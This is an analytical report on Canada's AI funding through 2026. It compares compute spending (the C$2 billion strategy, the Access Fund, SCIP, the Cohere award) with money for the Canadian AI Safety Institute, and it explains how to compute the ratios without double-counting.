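The OECD policy database entry *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026) describes CAISI as a body established to evaluate advanced models for safety risks. When CAISI launched, however, Ottawa had not yet decided which risks to test for or whether to seek access to models before their release, a senior official told Hemmadi. CAISI has no regulatory powers, so it cannot force a developer to hand over a model. Britain's institute had trouble getting access to models despite its voluntary agreements with developers.

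Most of CAISI's publicly known tests are joint exercises with other countries. In February 2025, at the AI summit in Paris, it published results with its partners in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It later joined tests led by Singapore and Britain of how models perform in different languages, contributing work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. CAISI and Australia lead the network's research on AI-generated content and published a research agenda in July 2025. These contributions are useful, but they differ from having a team that can examine a powerful new model alone and at short notice.

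CAISI later published its own guidance on testing. The first blog post on its web page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, is dated 8 July 2026 and covers what evaluators should disclose about their tests. ISED lists a memorandum with the Toronto AI developer Cohere as a partnership for safety research and testing, but the only Cohere memorandum for which ISED gives a date, August 2025, is mainly about using AI tools to improve public services.

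A small institute has sensible reasons to work this way. Large AI companies want governments to share tests so that they don't have to submit the same model to every country. Melika Carroll, Cohere's head of government affairs, made a similar argument for start-ups, which have less time and money for testing, and suggested that governments recognise one another's results. A country that relies on shared tests saves money but has less say over what they cover. It also needs some experts of its own to judge whether a partner's results are sound.

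### The UK partnership of October 2026

Canada and Britain renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October 2026, when Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, visited London. The agreement builds on one from May 2024. According to ISED's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), the two governments will work on common security standards and exchange information about the most advanced models. They can share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with Australia, New Zealand and the United States.

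The statement announced no money. The two governments promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests, which could do the most to strengthen CAISI's technical work. Regular access to British test methods and findings could still be very useful to an institute of CAISI's size, but it doesn't increase Canada's safety funding. If the exchanges go ahead, Canada will have to pay for its part with CAISI's existing funds or new money.

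## Where the C$2 billion for compute goes

By early December 2026, the government had assigned about C$530 million, a little over a quarter of the C$2 billion, to named recipients. It had not yet chosen a builder for the most expensive item, a public supercomputer. ISED has not publicly reserved any of the money for safety research, although academic safety researchers can use some of the machines the money pays for.

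At the launch in December 2024, the Government of Canada divided the strategy into three elements:

- up to C$700 million for commercial data centres, through the AI Compute Challenge
- up to C$300 million for firms' computing bills, through the AI Compute Access Fund
- up to C$1 billion for public computing infrastructure

Of the C$1 billion for public infrastructure, ISED allocates C$705 million to SCIP, C$95 million to a smaller secure facility and C$200 million to near-term upgrades of existing machines. The other two elements bring the total to C$2 billion.

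Some published breakdowns differ. BetaKit's *Federal government outlines $2 billion in AI compute spending commitment* lists C$1.3 billion for computing infrastructure and C$700 million for data centres because it groups the Access Fund with the public machines. The OECD's policy database entry, *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (AI SCIP) / Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026), lists streams of C$705 million, C$700 million and C$200 million, which total C$1,605 million. It leaves out the Access Fund and the secure facility, which make up the other C$395 million. The entry also names the wrong leaders for SCIP, a mix-up with the secure facility.

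### The AI Compute Challenge

The Challenge pays part of the cost of private data centres that specialise in AI. Companies, industry consortia and partnerships between industry and universities can apply at any time, and ISED gives priority to projects that are ready to start. According to ISED's *AI Compute Challenge*, the department prefers complete data centres but will also consider projects to develop energy-efficient components, such as chips. Applicants should raise as much other money as they can, including from provinces.

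In return, the government wants data centres that keep sensitive data in Canada and offer Canadian firms "substantial" capacity at "competitive rates". ISED doesn't quantify either phrase in its call, so outsiders can't easily judge whether a project has met these conditions.

The case for a subsidy rests on how developers finance data centres. They need customers to commit to large purchases before construction starts, and demand is so high that they can choose among buyers. A foreign company with a strong credit rating is a safer customer than a young Canadian one, as Scott (2026), in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*, explained. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister who helped design the Compute Strategy, described the start-ups' position as a "chicken-and-egg" problem. (The 500-megawatt pledge of November 2026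 addresses the same problem through financial guarantees, separately from the Challenge.)

The first award, of up to C$240 million, went to the AI developer Cohere. Chrystia Freeland, then finance minister, announced it on 6 December 2024 (Department of Finance Canada, *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere to scale-up AI compute*, 2024). The Challenge had opened only the day before, so the government and Cohere must have been negotiating before other companies could apply. The government completed the award the following March (Government of Canada, 2025).

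Cohere will be the anchor tenant, not the owner, of the data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. An anchor tenant is a large customer whose commitment makes the building easier to finance. The partner for the facility is CoreWeave, an American cloud company. Federal money helps Cohere buy computing time there to train its models. ISED's *Strategic Response Fund*, a public statement on the project, gives a total cost of C$725 million, so the federal share is at most 33 per cent. Early news reports called the data centre "multibillion-dollar". The figures may differ because the C$725 million is the cost of the project that ISED is supporting, and CoreWeave may spend more on the site.

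In the federal grants database, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists the C$240 million as a contribution under an agreement that runs from 10 March 2025 to 30 April 2049. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so the 24-year agreement will probably outlast the first equipment in the data centre.

Canada benefits from the deal partly by keeping Cohere in the country. A senior official told The Logic that the data centre would let Cohere move some of its computing north and ground the company in the Canadian market. The official also said the government had received assurances that the facility would open in 2025. ISED said in the grants database that the deal would also give Canadian AI developers in general access to advanced domestic computing, but Cohere is the only developer that receives money directly under the agreement.

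When the strategy came out, Dana O'Born of the Council of Canadian Innovators, a lobby group for Canadian technology companies, told BetaKit that the money should not "simply flow to foreign AI companies or large multinational infrastructure providers". The Cohere award only partly avoids this. Cohere, a Canadian company, receives the subsidy and decides what to train, but it spends the money at an American supplier.

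Cohere's C$240 million left C$460 million of the Challenge's C$700 million for other projects. The Challenge does not include two later federal measures, the call for data centres of more than 100 megawatts that closed in February 2026 and the financial stake in Cohere that the government announced in October 2026.

### The AI Compute Access Fund

The Access Fund is open to companies incorporated in Canada with fewer than 500 employees. They must either earn revenue or have raised Series A financing, usually a start-up's first large round of venture capital. They must also be developing an AI product or service, have a plan to sell it, and already have an agreement with a computing provider. The fund covers projects with computing costs between C$100,000 and C$5 million, according to Riehl (2026), in *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access*.

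A firm with C$1 million in eligible costs could receive up to C$670,000 under the 2025 rules. Under the November 2026 rules, it can receive up to C$800,000 if it uses a provider that counts as sovereign, or up to C$500,000 if it uses the Canadian subsidiary of a foreign provider. This difference of up to C$300,000 means the firm will choose the sovereign provider unless the foreign subsidiary is much cheaper.

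At the higher rate of 80 per cent, C$300 million supports C$375 million of computing, compared with about C$448 million at 67 per cent. The government will get less computing for each dollar but create more demand for Canadian-owned providers, which Solomon presented as a way to support investment in infrastructure that Canadians own and operate. The subsidy pays for firms' computing time and leaves the government with no machines.

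ISED has announced two rounds of awards:

| Announced | Firms | C$ million, awarded | Average per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2026 | 44 | 66 | C$1.5 million |
| 26 November 2026 | 45 | 52 | C$1.2 million |
| **Total** | **89** | **118** | **C$1.3 million** |

The winners work in fields such as life sciences, energy, farming and finance. Second-round winners include Solink, an Ottawa company that makes video surveillance technology, and myStoria, a virtual health care platform in Kitchener. None of this is safety research, although a company selling tools to test or monitor AI models could presumably qualify.

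The fund has been slow for a programme meant to meet firms' immediate needs. It stopped taking proposals in July 2025, and ISED announced the first awards ten months later. Riehl reported that demand far exceeded the C$300 million, so a lack of applicants does not explain the delay. The awards to date equal 39 per cent of the original fund, or 12 per cent if the further C$700 million the government has promised is included. The original C$300 million is the right figure to compare with CAISI's C$50 million, because both came from the 2024 budget. ISED is now taking proposals again, starting with health and life sciences projects.

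### The public supercomputer

SCIP has moved more slowly than the Access Fund. ISED first asked for statements of interest in February 2025, according to Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps notes on national programmes. Companies could take part on their own at that stage, but by the time the full competition opened in April 2026, they could join a bid only as partners of a university or non-profit.

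Applications closed on 1 June 2026. According to ISED's *SCIP Call for Applications* (2026), a set of slides for bidders, the department expected to notify the winner in fall 2026. On 30 October, however, Solomon said the announcement would come "early in the new year" (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). In November, the programme's web page, ISED's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program*, listed the competition as closed and named no winner.

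The winner must plan to offer significant service about 18 months after it signs an agreement with ISED. If it signs in March 2027, researchers could start using the machine in September 2028, nearly four and a half years after the budget that announced it. Full capacity could come later. Signing could also come months after the winner is announced, since the Cohere agreement took three months to complete after its announcement.

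ISED will choose a single winner, either one organisation or a consortium. Technical execution counts for 60 per cent of the score, including how quickly a bidder can get chips running and whether it has secured electricity. The other 40 per cent covers the programme's priorities, such as sovereignty and economic benefit. ISED did not set a minimum number of chips because chip prices are unstable. No one outside the competition can say how much computing power the money will buy until ISED publishes the winning design.

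Britain's government put £225 million (roughly C$390 million) into Isambard-AI, the world's 11th-fastest supercomputer at its launch in July 2025, according to *Canada needs a builder for one of the world's most powerful supercomputers* (Hemmadi, 2026). Canada had no machine in the top 50 that November. Its Fir system at Simon Fraser University, which cost C$80 million in public money, ranked 78th. By this rough comparison, even the original C$705 million seems enough for an internationally competitive machine, though SCIP must also pay for years of operation, and chips now cost more than when Britain bought its own.

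Simon Fraser University has joined Queen's University in a bid for a national supercomputing system. Queen's would host the machine, which would rank among the world's ten fastest, according to The Queen's Journal's *Queen's, Simon Fraser University partner on bid for national supercomputing system*. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada has also publicly expressed interest. The Alliance received C$341 million from ISED in April 2025, but that money came from a different programme and is not part of the C$2 billion.

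The machine will serve companies as well as academics. Bidders must explain how they would give industry a portion of the computing time, and the operator may charge companies for that time if it puts the revenue back into the system. ISED has yet to select a second organisation to run the National Service Layer, which covers training, user support and the allocation of computing time.

### The secure facility and the near-term upgrades

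Shared Services Canada, the agency that provides IT to federal departments, will lead the C$95 million secure facility with the NRC. Government and industry will use it for research and development, including national security work, according to ISED's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*. ISED has published far less about this facility than about SCIP, and it is unclear whether the full C$95 million is still available for it.

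Budget 2025 proposed C$925.6 million for large public AI infrastructure and counted C$800 million of that as money the government had already set aside. That C$800 million equals SCIP's C$705 million plus the secure facility's C$95 million. Adding the other C$125.6 million to SCIP's original budget gives C$830.6 million, but ISED is offering the supercomputer's builder about C$890 million. Some of the difference may have come from the secure facility's money. The longer period may also explain it, since the offer covers seven years and the budget figure covers five.

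The C$200 million for upgrades has moved fastest, as it was meant to. During the 2024 consultations, researchers and companies had told the government that new infrastructure would take too long to meet their immediate needs. OECD lists these amounts:

| Recipient | C$ million | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Research Alliance of Canada | 85 | Expand the shared machines that academics use |
| Amii, Mila and the Vector Institute | 60 | Expand the national AI institutes' computing |
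| VITAL | 30 | Build infrastructure for AI that uses Canadian health data |
| Remainder | 25 | Probably the NRC |

The last row is an inference. ISED names the NRC's own computing facility as another recipient but gives no amount, and C$25 million remains after subtracting the other three amounts. The Alliance's share covers 2025 to 2027, according to Lockwood.

### What safety researchers can use

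Compute spending supports safety work only if safety researchers can get time on the machines. Their chances of getting it vary widely between parts of the programme.

For now, safety researchers benefit most from the near-term upgrades. The three national institutes, which employ many of the researchers on CAISI's grants, share C$60 million for computing, more than CAISI's entire C$50 million from Budget 2024. University researchers elsewhere can apply for time on the Alliance's machines, but those who work on safety compete with colleagues who study proteins, climate or better chatbots. The Alliance had far too few AI chips to meet demand in 2022. More machines will shorten the wait but won't give safety research priority.

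The supercomputer could eventually matter more. Canadian researchers in any field should be able to seek time on it, and SCIP can fund work on the safe use of AI but does not have to. ISED did not reserve a share for safety research or for CAISI, and its criteria give bids no extra points for supporting such research. ISED required bidders to plan for industry's share, so it could also have asked for a safety plan.

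A rule giving safety researchers a small fixed share of the computing time, or letting CAISI request time at short notice, would be easy to write, and there is still time to add one. No organisation has yet taken on the role of allocating the time, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada has told bidders to expect further information about the service layer. Without such a rule, a team that needs to examine a new model within days may have to wait for the same allocation process as everyone else.

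Unlike academics, CAISI's own government researchers are not clearly covered by SCIP, whose objectives mention researchers and businesses but not federal departments. ISED does say that its public infrastructure as a whole will serve government too. The secure facility looks like a better fit for them because the NRC, which carries out CAISI's government-directed research, will help lead it. Tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, can also produce results that a government would not want on a shared university machine. ISED has not yet publicly promised CAISI any time at the facility.

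The commercial programmes offer researchers less. Universities, government laboratories and non-profits can't apply to the Access Fund, which is for companies with a product to sell. A data centre built with Challenge money could rent capacity to a safety laboratory, but in its call ISED promises good prices to Canadian firms and does not mention researchers. Separately from the C$2 billion, Canada joined Europe's shared supercomputing network in October 2026, and its researchers will be able to apply for time on JUPITER, a powerful machine in Germany.

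The 40 to 1 ratio of compute to safety spending would fall if safety researchers used some of the C$1 billion in public infrastructure and their share were counted as safety spending. If they used 1 per cent, C$10 million would move to the safety side, giving C$1,990 million against C$60 million, or 33 to 1. If they used 5 per cent, the amount moved would be C$50 million, equal to CAISI's whole original budget, and the ratio would fall to 19.5 to 1. Both percentages are hypothetical, and most of the machines do not exist yet, so neither result should replace the 40 to 1 ratio.

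### Announced, awarded and spent

The table below covers only the original C$2 billion, as of early December 2026. It counts the three named allocations for near-term upgrades as awards, and counts both rounds of the Access Fund against the first C$300 million. The Challenge amount includes only Cohere's award, so any later award would raise it.

On this basis, the compute awards total C$533 million. CAISI's comparable award is ISED's C$27 million agreement with CIFAR, so the ratio is about 20 to 1. That is half the ratio for announced money, mostly because of timing. If ISED signs a supercomputer agreement in 2027, SCIP's original C$705 million alone will raise the ratio to about 46 to 1. The other C$23 million for CAISI pays for work inside government, and most of it may never appear as an award.

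The largest gap is in payments. An agreement's value is the most that ISED may pay under it, and departments usually pay contributions as recipients incur costs. Cohere's C$240 million and the Access Fund's C$118 million are therefore not yet amounts spent.

| Part of the C$2 billion | Announced (C$ million) | Awarded (C$ million) | Spent (C$ million) | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Compute Challenge | 700 | 240 | Not established | Cohere's data centre promised for 2025; opening not confirmed |
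| AI Compute Access Fund | 300 | 118 | Not established | 89 firms chosen; new call open |
| SCIP | 705 | 0 | 0 to a builder | Winner expected in early 2027 |
| Secure facility | 95 | Not established | Not established | Shared Services Canada and the NRC to lead; no confirmed opening date |
| Near-term upgrades | 200 | 175 | Not established | About C$25 million without a confirmed recipient |
| **Total** | **2,000** | **533, with gaps** | **Not established** | |

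## How to add the money of 2025 and 2026 without counting it twice

By early December 2026, the government had announced about C$2.83 billion for compute and C$100 million for CAISI, a ratio of about 28 to 1. Adding up the headline figures gives a higher ratio because the government announced some of the compute money more than once.

The table lists the announcements that could change either total. All amounts are announced, in millions of Canadian dollars.

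| Announcement | Compute, headline | Compute, new money | CAISI, new money | Compute to date | CAISI to date | Ratio to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 2024, April 2024 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 50 | 2,000 | 50 | 40 to 1 |
| Budget 2025, November 2025 | 925.6 | 125.6 | 0 | 2,125.6 | 50 | 43 to 1 |
| AI for All, June 2026 | 700 | 700 | 50 | 2,825.6 | 100 | 28 to 1 |
| Budget 2026, 5 November 2026 | 500 megawatts | None entered | None identified | 2,825.6 | 100 | 28 to 1 |
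| Access Fund, 26 November 2026 | 700 | 0 | 0 | 2,825.6 | 100 | 28 to 1 |

Budget 2025 slightly raised the ratio of compute to CAISI funding because it added money for compute but not for CAISI. AI for All then lowered the ratio by doubling CAISI's total while increasing compute's by a third. The ratio for all the new money since Budget 2024 is 16.5 to 1 (825.6 ÷ 50).

The table leaves out AI money for other purposes. In the 2024 Fall Economic Statement, for example, the government provided C$150 million for industry-led innovation clusters and C$24 million for commercial work at the national AI institutes, according to ISED's June 2026 briefing note. Budget 2025 also included C$4.5 million a year for Statistics Canada to measure AI use, all from the agency's existing funds.

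### Where Budget 2025's C$800 million came from

Budget 2025, published on 4 November 2025, included C$925.6 million for public AI infrastructure, but the government had already set aside C$800 million of that. Only C$125.6 million, or 14 per cent, was new.

Published accounts disagree about which earlier plan contained the C$800 million. Signal49's *The Future is Now* and a report by the technology news site MobileSyrup trace it to Budget 2024. So does Lewis (2025), who refers to "the last federal budget" in *Carney's budget reveals $925.6 million plan to support 'sovereign public AI infrastructure'*. The Dais' *Reflections on Canada's 2025 Federal Budget* instead traces it to the Fall Economic Statement of December 2024, and misprints the sum as C$800 billion.

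The date of the C$800 million determines whether to count it separately from the original C$2 billion. If it came from Budget 2024, it is part of the C$2 billion, and a second entry would double-count it. If the Fall Economic Statement had added it on top of the C$2 billion, it would not be new money in November 2025 but would still belong in the table. Total compute funding would then be C$3,625.6 million, and the ratio would be about 36 to 1.

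The C$800 million very likely came from Budget 2024. It exactly matches the combined budgets of SCIP and the secure facility, which are both public AI infrastructure projects. ISED's briefing note lists the AI money in the Fall Economic Statement, and none of it is for compute.

The size of the supercomputer programme, which draws on both budgets, also suggests that the C$800 million overlaps with SCIP's original C$705 million. If they were separate, the C$705 million and the C$925.6 million would together give the government more than C$1.6 billion for public AI infrastructure, nearly twice the roughly C$890 million it is offering the builder. It could be holding the rest for other projects, but it has not announced any on that scale.

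In AI for All (*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Government of Canada, 2026), ministers promised to keep delivering "more than $2 billion in existing investments" in compute. That wording also suggests a total of C$2,125.6 million, since it would be an odd way to describe C$2,925.6 million.

ISED has not confirmed that the C$800 million is the money for SCIP and the secure facility, so this is an inference. The Dais could also be partly right. The government divided the C$2 billion in the same month as the Fall Economic Statement, and the statement may have included a revised schedule for money announced that April. In that case, the C$800 million would appear in both documents but still count only once.

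The Dais and the other accounts agree that most of the money was old. According to the Dais, almost 90 per cent of Budget 2025's direct AI funding was not new. The figures above give 87 per cent if they include Statistics Canada's money.

In a Senate of Canada exchange, a questioner described the C$2 billion of Budget 2024 as "followed by another $1 billion in Budget 2025" and asked how the two sums would work together. Senator Pierre Moreau, the government's representative, gave the newer figure as C$925 million. Adding either figure to the C$2 billion gives roughly C$3 billion, which counts about C$800 million twice. The C$1 billion might be a rounded figure, or it might come from coverage that combined AI with quantum computing, such as MobileSyrup's report of more than C$1 billion for the two together.

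### What AI for All added

In AI for All, the government promised C$50 million for CAISI to track emerging risks, advance technical research and evaluate AI models. It also promised an additional C$700 million for the Access Fund, 14 times the new money for CAISI.

That looks like a large shift towards safety compared with the 40 to 1 of Budget 2024. But CAISI's share of the package hardly changed:

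| C$ million, announced | Budget 2024 | Share | AI for All | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 50 | 2.1% | 50 | 2.1% |
| Compute | 2,000 | 83% | 700 | 30% |
| Everything else | 355.1 | 15% | 1,610 | 68% |
| **Total** | **2,405.1** | | **2,360** | |

The ratio fell because compute received a smaller share of the package, and most of the difference went to business and health. The government promised C$500 million through the regional development agencies to help firms adopt and sell AI, and another C$500 million for a fund to invest in Canadian technology companies. Health projects received C$400 million.

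In June 2026 ISED had yet to choose a builder for the supercomputer, and most of the original C$2 billion had no named recipient. The government had less reason to announce more money for compute while it still had money to commit, so a smaller sum doesn't necessarily mean it had lost interest.

The C$2,360 million total is the sum of the ten items that the strategy presents as new and gives a cost for. Riehl (2026), in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*, put the total at C$2.3 billion, which would make CAISI's share 2.2 per cent. Neither total is complete, because the strategy gives no cost for some plans, such as increasing the number of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs from 130 to nearly 200.

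Several larger sums in the strategy are not new. The C$1.75 billion to encourage venture capital and the C$1.7 billion to attract skilled people both come from Budget 2025. The strategy presents C$500 million in financing from the Business Development Bank of Canada, a federal lender, as an existing programme that the government will use. It also includes the public supercomputer, this time without a price. This is the same machine that appeared in two budgets and a call for applications.

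The government's new promise of C$100 million to extend VITAL, the health data platform, to five more provinces could arguably count as compute, since ISED had counted VITAL's earlier C$30 million as part of the Compute Strategy. Counting the new money would raise the ratio for AI for All to 16 to 1 and the ratio to date to 29 to 1. The table at the start of this section leaves it out because AI for All lists it under data, separately from compute.

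### The missing periods

The strategy gives no time period for either CAISI's C$50 million or the Access Fund's C$700 million. In the launch announcement, the Prime Minister of Canada said the strategy would introduce laws, investments and programmes "over the next five years". That period applies to the strategy as a whole, and individual programmes could be shorter.

*Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site, gives the Access Fund's end date as 31 March 2030. If that is right, the new C$700 million covers at most four fiscal years, from 2026–27 to 2029–30, at an average of C$175 million a year.

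For CAISI, the period determines whether the institute becomes larger or just lasts longer. Its original funding averages C$10 million a year and ends in March 2029. Here are three ways the government could schedule the second C$50 million:

| Period for the new C$50 million | CAISI's total annual budget | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three years, 2026–27 to 2028–29 | About C$27 million | Much larger, but still ends in March 2029 |
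| Five years, 2026–27 to 2030–31 | C$20 million to March 2029, then C$10 million | Twice the size for three years, then back to its original size for two |
| Five years, 2029–30 to 2033–34 | C$10 million throughout | Same size, five more years |

The last schedule is unlikely because it would fund no expansion until 2029, and the government has promised to "expand the capabilities" of the institute. The five-year schedule starting in 2026–27 fits the Prime Minister's announcement best, but the government has not confirmed it.

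Annual ratios for the new money are unreliable because they depend on how many years CAISI's new money covers. With C$175 million a year for the Access Fund, the ratio would be 17.5 to 1 if it covered five years and 10.5 to 1 if it covered three. The 14 to 1 ratio is reliable only as a comparison of totals.

### The Access Fund announcement of November 2026

On 26 November 2026, Evan Solomon opened the Access Fund's next phase in Toronto. Some trade coverage presented the C$700 million as if it were new that day. Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund* reported that the government "has announced" the expansion, and Faisal wrote that Canada was putting in "another $700 million".

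Riehl correctly traced the money to the June strategy. Readers can also catch the mistake from the other two articles, because both give the fund's new total as C$1 billion, which is the original C$300 million plus June's C$700 million. A second C$700 million would have made the total C$1.7 billion.

The news that day was the higher subsidy, the new call for proposals and the second round of awards. The awards come out of the fund, so they don't increase the total.

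Most of the easy mistakes make the ratio too high:

| What someone might do | Compute, C$ million | CAISI, C$ million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each sum once | 2,825.6 | 100 | 28 to 1 |
| Add the Access Fund's full C$1 billion in June, although C$300 million was in the original C$2 billion | 3,125.6 | 100 | 31 to 1 |
| Add the C$700 million in both June and November | 3,525.6 | 100 | 35 to 1 |
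| Add all C$925.6 million from Budget 2025 | 3,625.6 | 100 | 36 to 1 |
| Add all of Budget 2025's money and count the C$700 million twice | 4,325.6 | 100 | 43 to 1 |
| Update compute but leave CAISI at its original C$50 million | 2,825.6 | 50 | 57 to 1 |

Double-counting both sums would make the ratio of compute spending to CAISI funding appear to have risen since 2024, when it fell. Leaving out CAISI's second C$50 million would distort the ratio even more, because a small change in the smaller number has a large effect on it.

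The wording of an announcement often shows that some of the money has been announced before. "Including" may introduce money from an earlier plan, as it did in Budget 2025, and "bringing the total to" usually means that the larger figure contains old money. "Additional" is more likely to mean new money, but a reader still has to check when the government first described the same sum that way.

### Why 500 megawatts is not spending

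Scott reported that the government plans to use "financial tools, such as backstops and offtake agreements" to deliver the 500 megawatts it promised in Budget 2026. A backstop is a promise to cover a loss or shortfall if someone else fails to pay. An offtake agreement is a promise to buy something before the seller has produced it.

The plan was still being developed in November 2026. Scott expected the government to group start-ups and guarantee that someone would buy the computing time they had committed to. That would make the start-ups safer customers for a data centre developer. Ottawa has used similar tools for carbon capture and mining projects.

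The cost of a government guarantee is hard to enter in the total. Suppose a group of start-ups agrees to buy C$100 million of computing time and the government guarantees the purchase.

- If the start-ups buy all of it, the government pays nothing.
- If they buy only C$70 million, the government owes up to C$30 million, and could recover some of that by selling the unused time to someone else.
- If they all fail before buying anything, the government could owe the full C$100 million.

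The guarantee has a face value of C$100 million, but its eventual cost could be anywhere from zero to that amount. A better estimate is the expected loss, which would be C$6 million if there were a 20 per cent chance of a C$30 million shortfall and no other risk. Nobody outside the government can calculate this for the 500 megawatts without knowing how much the government will guarantee, for how long and for which companies.

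An offtake agreement can cost more than a backstop. If the government signs as the buyer, it has to pay for the computing time whether or not the start-ups want it. Its payments would be spending, and any income from reselling the time would reduce the net cost.

The cost of building 500 megawatts of data centres would also be a poor measure of federal spending, because the guarantees are meant to attract private capital, and investors and lenders would pay most of the construction costs. AI for All associated up to 2,300 megawatts of possible capacity with investments "in the tens of billions". If that phrase means C$20 billion, its lowest reading, 500 megawatts would cost about C$4.3 billion. Adding this to the compute total would raise the ratio from 28 to 1 to about 72 to 1.

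An earlier programme shows the risk of counting announced money as spending. In the Fall Economic Statement of December 2024, the Trudeau government committed C$15 billion in loans and equity to data centres backed by Canadian pension funds, hoping to generate C$45 billion in projects. The Logic reported that the programme never launched and that the Carney government did not revive it in Budget 2025. Adding the C$15 billion to the original C$2 billion would have given a ratio of compute spending to Safety Institute funding of 340 to 1, with most of the compute total coming from the programme that never launched.

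The ratio of 28 to 1 leaves out the guarantees, so it understates the government's support for compute. The guarantees expose taxpayers to losses and could do more for Canadian computing capacity than some grants. Canada has about 300 megawatts of AI data centre capacity, according to a Boston Consulting Group report that Scott cited, so another 500 would be a large increase. But AI for All includes an estimate that commercial users in Canada will need 5,500 megawatts by 2030, and 500 is only about 9 per cent of that. Sean Mullin, the former prime ministerial adviser, told Scott that the target was reasonable because it is large today but may be a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029.

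For now, the most accurate entry is "500 megawatts, cost unknown", listed outside the dollar totals. A dollar figure could be added if the government signed a purchase contract with a stated value, published an estimate of its expected losses, or made a payment under a guarantee.

### The call for data centres above 100 megawatts

The same caution applies to a call that the government opened on 15 January 2026 for Canadian firms and consortia to propose AI data centres with more than 100 megawatts of planned capacity. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres*, the centres had to serve a broad range of Canadian clients, and projects with a clear path to completion would get preference.

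Successful applicants do not automatically receive money, but they may sign a memorandum of understanding with the government to explore ways of supporting the project. Torys' *Canada promotes investment in sovereign, large‑scale AI data centres* (2026), an analysis by a Canadian law firm, found few details on how a memorandum would lead to support. ISED has mentioned investments through the Canada Infrastructure Bank, a federal lender, as one route. A loan from the bank would also need a separate column from grants, because the government gets the money back if the borrower repays it.

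The call closed on 15 February with more than 160 proposals. If each met the 100-megawatt minimum, they would total more than 16,000 megawatts, nearly three times the estimated commercial need for 2030. Developers will probably never build most of them. The number of proposals is good evidence of interest in federal support, but it can't be used to estimate how much support the government will give.

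By June 2026, the government was finalising partnerships for a proposed 850 megawatts by 2030. In May, the Government of Canada (2026) announced that it was advancing work under the initiative with one candidate, the telecommunications company TELUS.

The 850 megawatts and the 500 megawatts might also overlap, because a data centre from the January call could sell some of its capacity to start-ups under the guarantees of Budget 2026. Adding the two figures to get 1,350 megawatts could therefore count some machines twice, the same mistake as with the C$800 million.

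### Whether the later budgets changed CAISI's funding

Budget 2025 seems to have given CAISI no new money. ISED's briefing note does not list the institute among the budget's AI measures. This is weak evidence that the government had lost interest in safety, because its public consultation on AI strategy had ended only days earlier. The Dais concluded that ministers were holding back new AI programmes until they had considered the responses.

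Spending cuts are harder to rule out. Budget 2025 reduced spending across departments, and CAISI's office is part of a department. Seven months later, ISED still gave the institute's original funding as C$50 million over five years and described the money in AI for All as additional, which suggests the government had not formally reduced the total. But briefing notes often repeat the amount first announced, and ISED could have trimmed the institute's annual budget without changing that figure. ISED's schedule of C$6 million a year for CIFAR was published before Budget 2025, so it can't show whether cuts followed.

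Only a very large cut would change the comparison much. If ISED took 15 per cent from CAISI's original C$10 million in each of the three years from 2026–27, the institute would lose C$4.5 million and the ratio to date would rise from 28 to 1 to about 30 to 1. The loss would matter much more to researchers, because that money could pay for 45 of CIFAR's C$100,000 Catalyst Grants.

The evidence for Budget 2026 is thinner. The Government of Canada's *Chapter 5* (2026), the budget chapter on safety and sovereignty, opens with a list of its main new measures. The list covers defence, online safety and disaster preparedness and does not mention CAISI, but it could easily omit an item of C$50 million or less because defence dominates the chapter. NetNewsLedger also reported funding for AI governance in the budget, some of it possibly connected to the new digital regulator. "None identified" is therefore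 a more accurate entry for CAISI than zero.

If the budget's detailed tables contain money for CAISI, it could be the C$50 million promised in June. Governments often announce a programme in a strategy and then fund it in the next budget, and Budget 2026 was the first after AI for All. Likewise, any money for the Access Fund could be the C$700 million already promised. Only amounts beyond the June promises would change the totals.

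The Government Transformation Fund in Budget 2026 belongs in neither total. *Did the budget forget the internet… again?* (Osborne, 2026), an analysis for the Canadian Shield Institute, reports that the government committed C$1 billion to the fund for federal IT projects. Some projects may use AI or Canadian cloud providers, but the government has not described the fund as AI compute. Counting it as compute would raise the ratio to 38 to 1, even though the money could go largely to ordinary government software.

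## How to decide what else counts as safety spending

In April 2024, the definition of safety spending made little difference to the comparison. The ratio of compute to safety spending was 40 to 1 counting only CAISI, and 36 to 1 counting also the office that was to enforce a proposed AI law. By December 2026, the ratio could be as high as 28 to 1 or lower than 7 to 1, depending on the definition.

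In autumn 2026, the government offered up to C$150 million to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit laboratory in Montreal, and proposed C$176.3 million for a new regulator of privacy, social media and chatbots. Each sum was larger than the total it had promised CAISI.

### Three definitions

The narrowest definition counts only CAISI, at C$100 million. It measures what the government has promised its own safety institute, but the total depends on which organisation receives the money. If the government had sent LawZero's C$150 million through CAISI, the ratio would have fallen to 11 to 1 without any change in the research.

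A broader definition counts all technical research on making AI safe, whoever does it. This covers work on how AI systems fail and how to detect or prevent those failures. Funding for CAISI and LawZero totals C$250 million, which is a minimum because other federal research money also pays for some safety work. In an April 2024 release, the Prime Minister of Canada reported that the three federal granting agencies had awarded C$936.8 million for AI-related research since 2017–18, but gave no separate figure for safety.

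The broadest definition also counts spending on regulating harms from AI. A regulator can protect people by ordering a company to fix a dangerous chatbot, which researchers can't do. Including the new regulator brings the total to C$426.3 million.

The table divides the C$2,825.6 million of new compute money announced since April 2024 by each safety total.

| What counts as safety | C$ million, announced | Compute to safety |
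|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 100 | 28 to 1 |
| CAISI and LawZero | 250 | 11 to 1 |
| CAISI and the new regulator | 276.3 | 10 to 1 |
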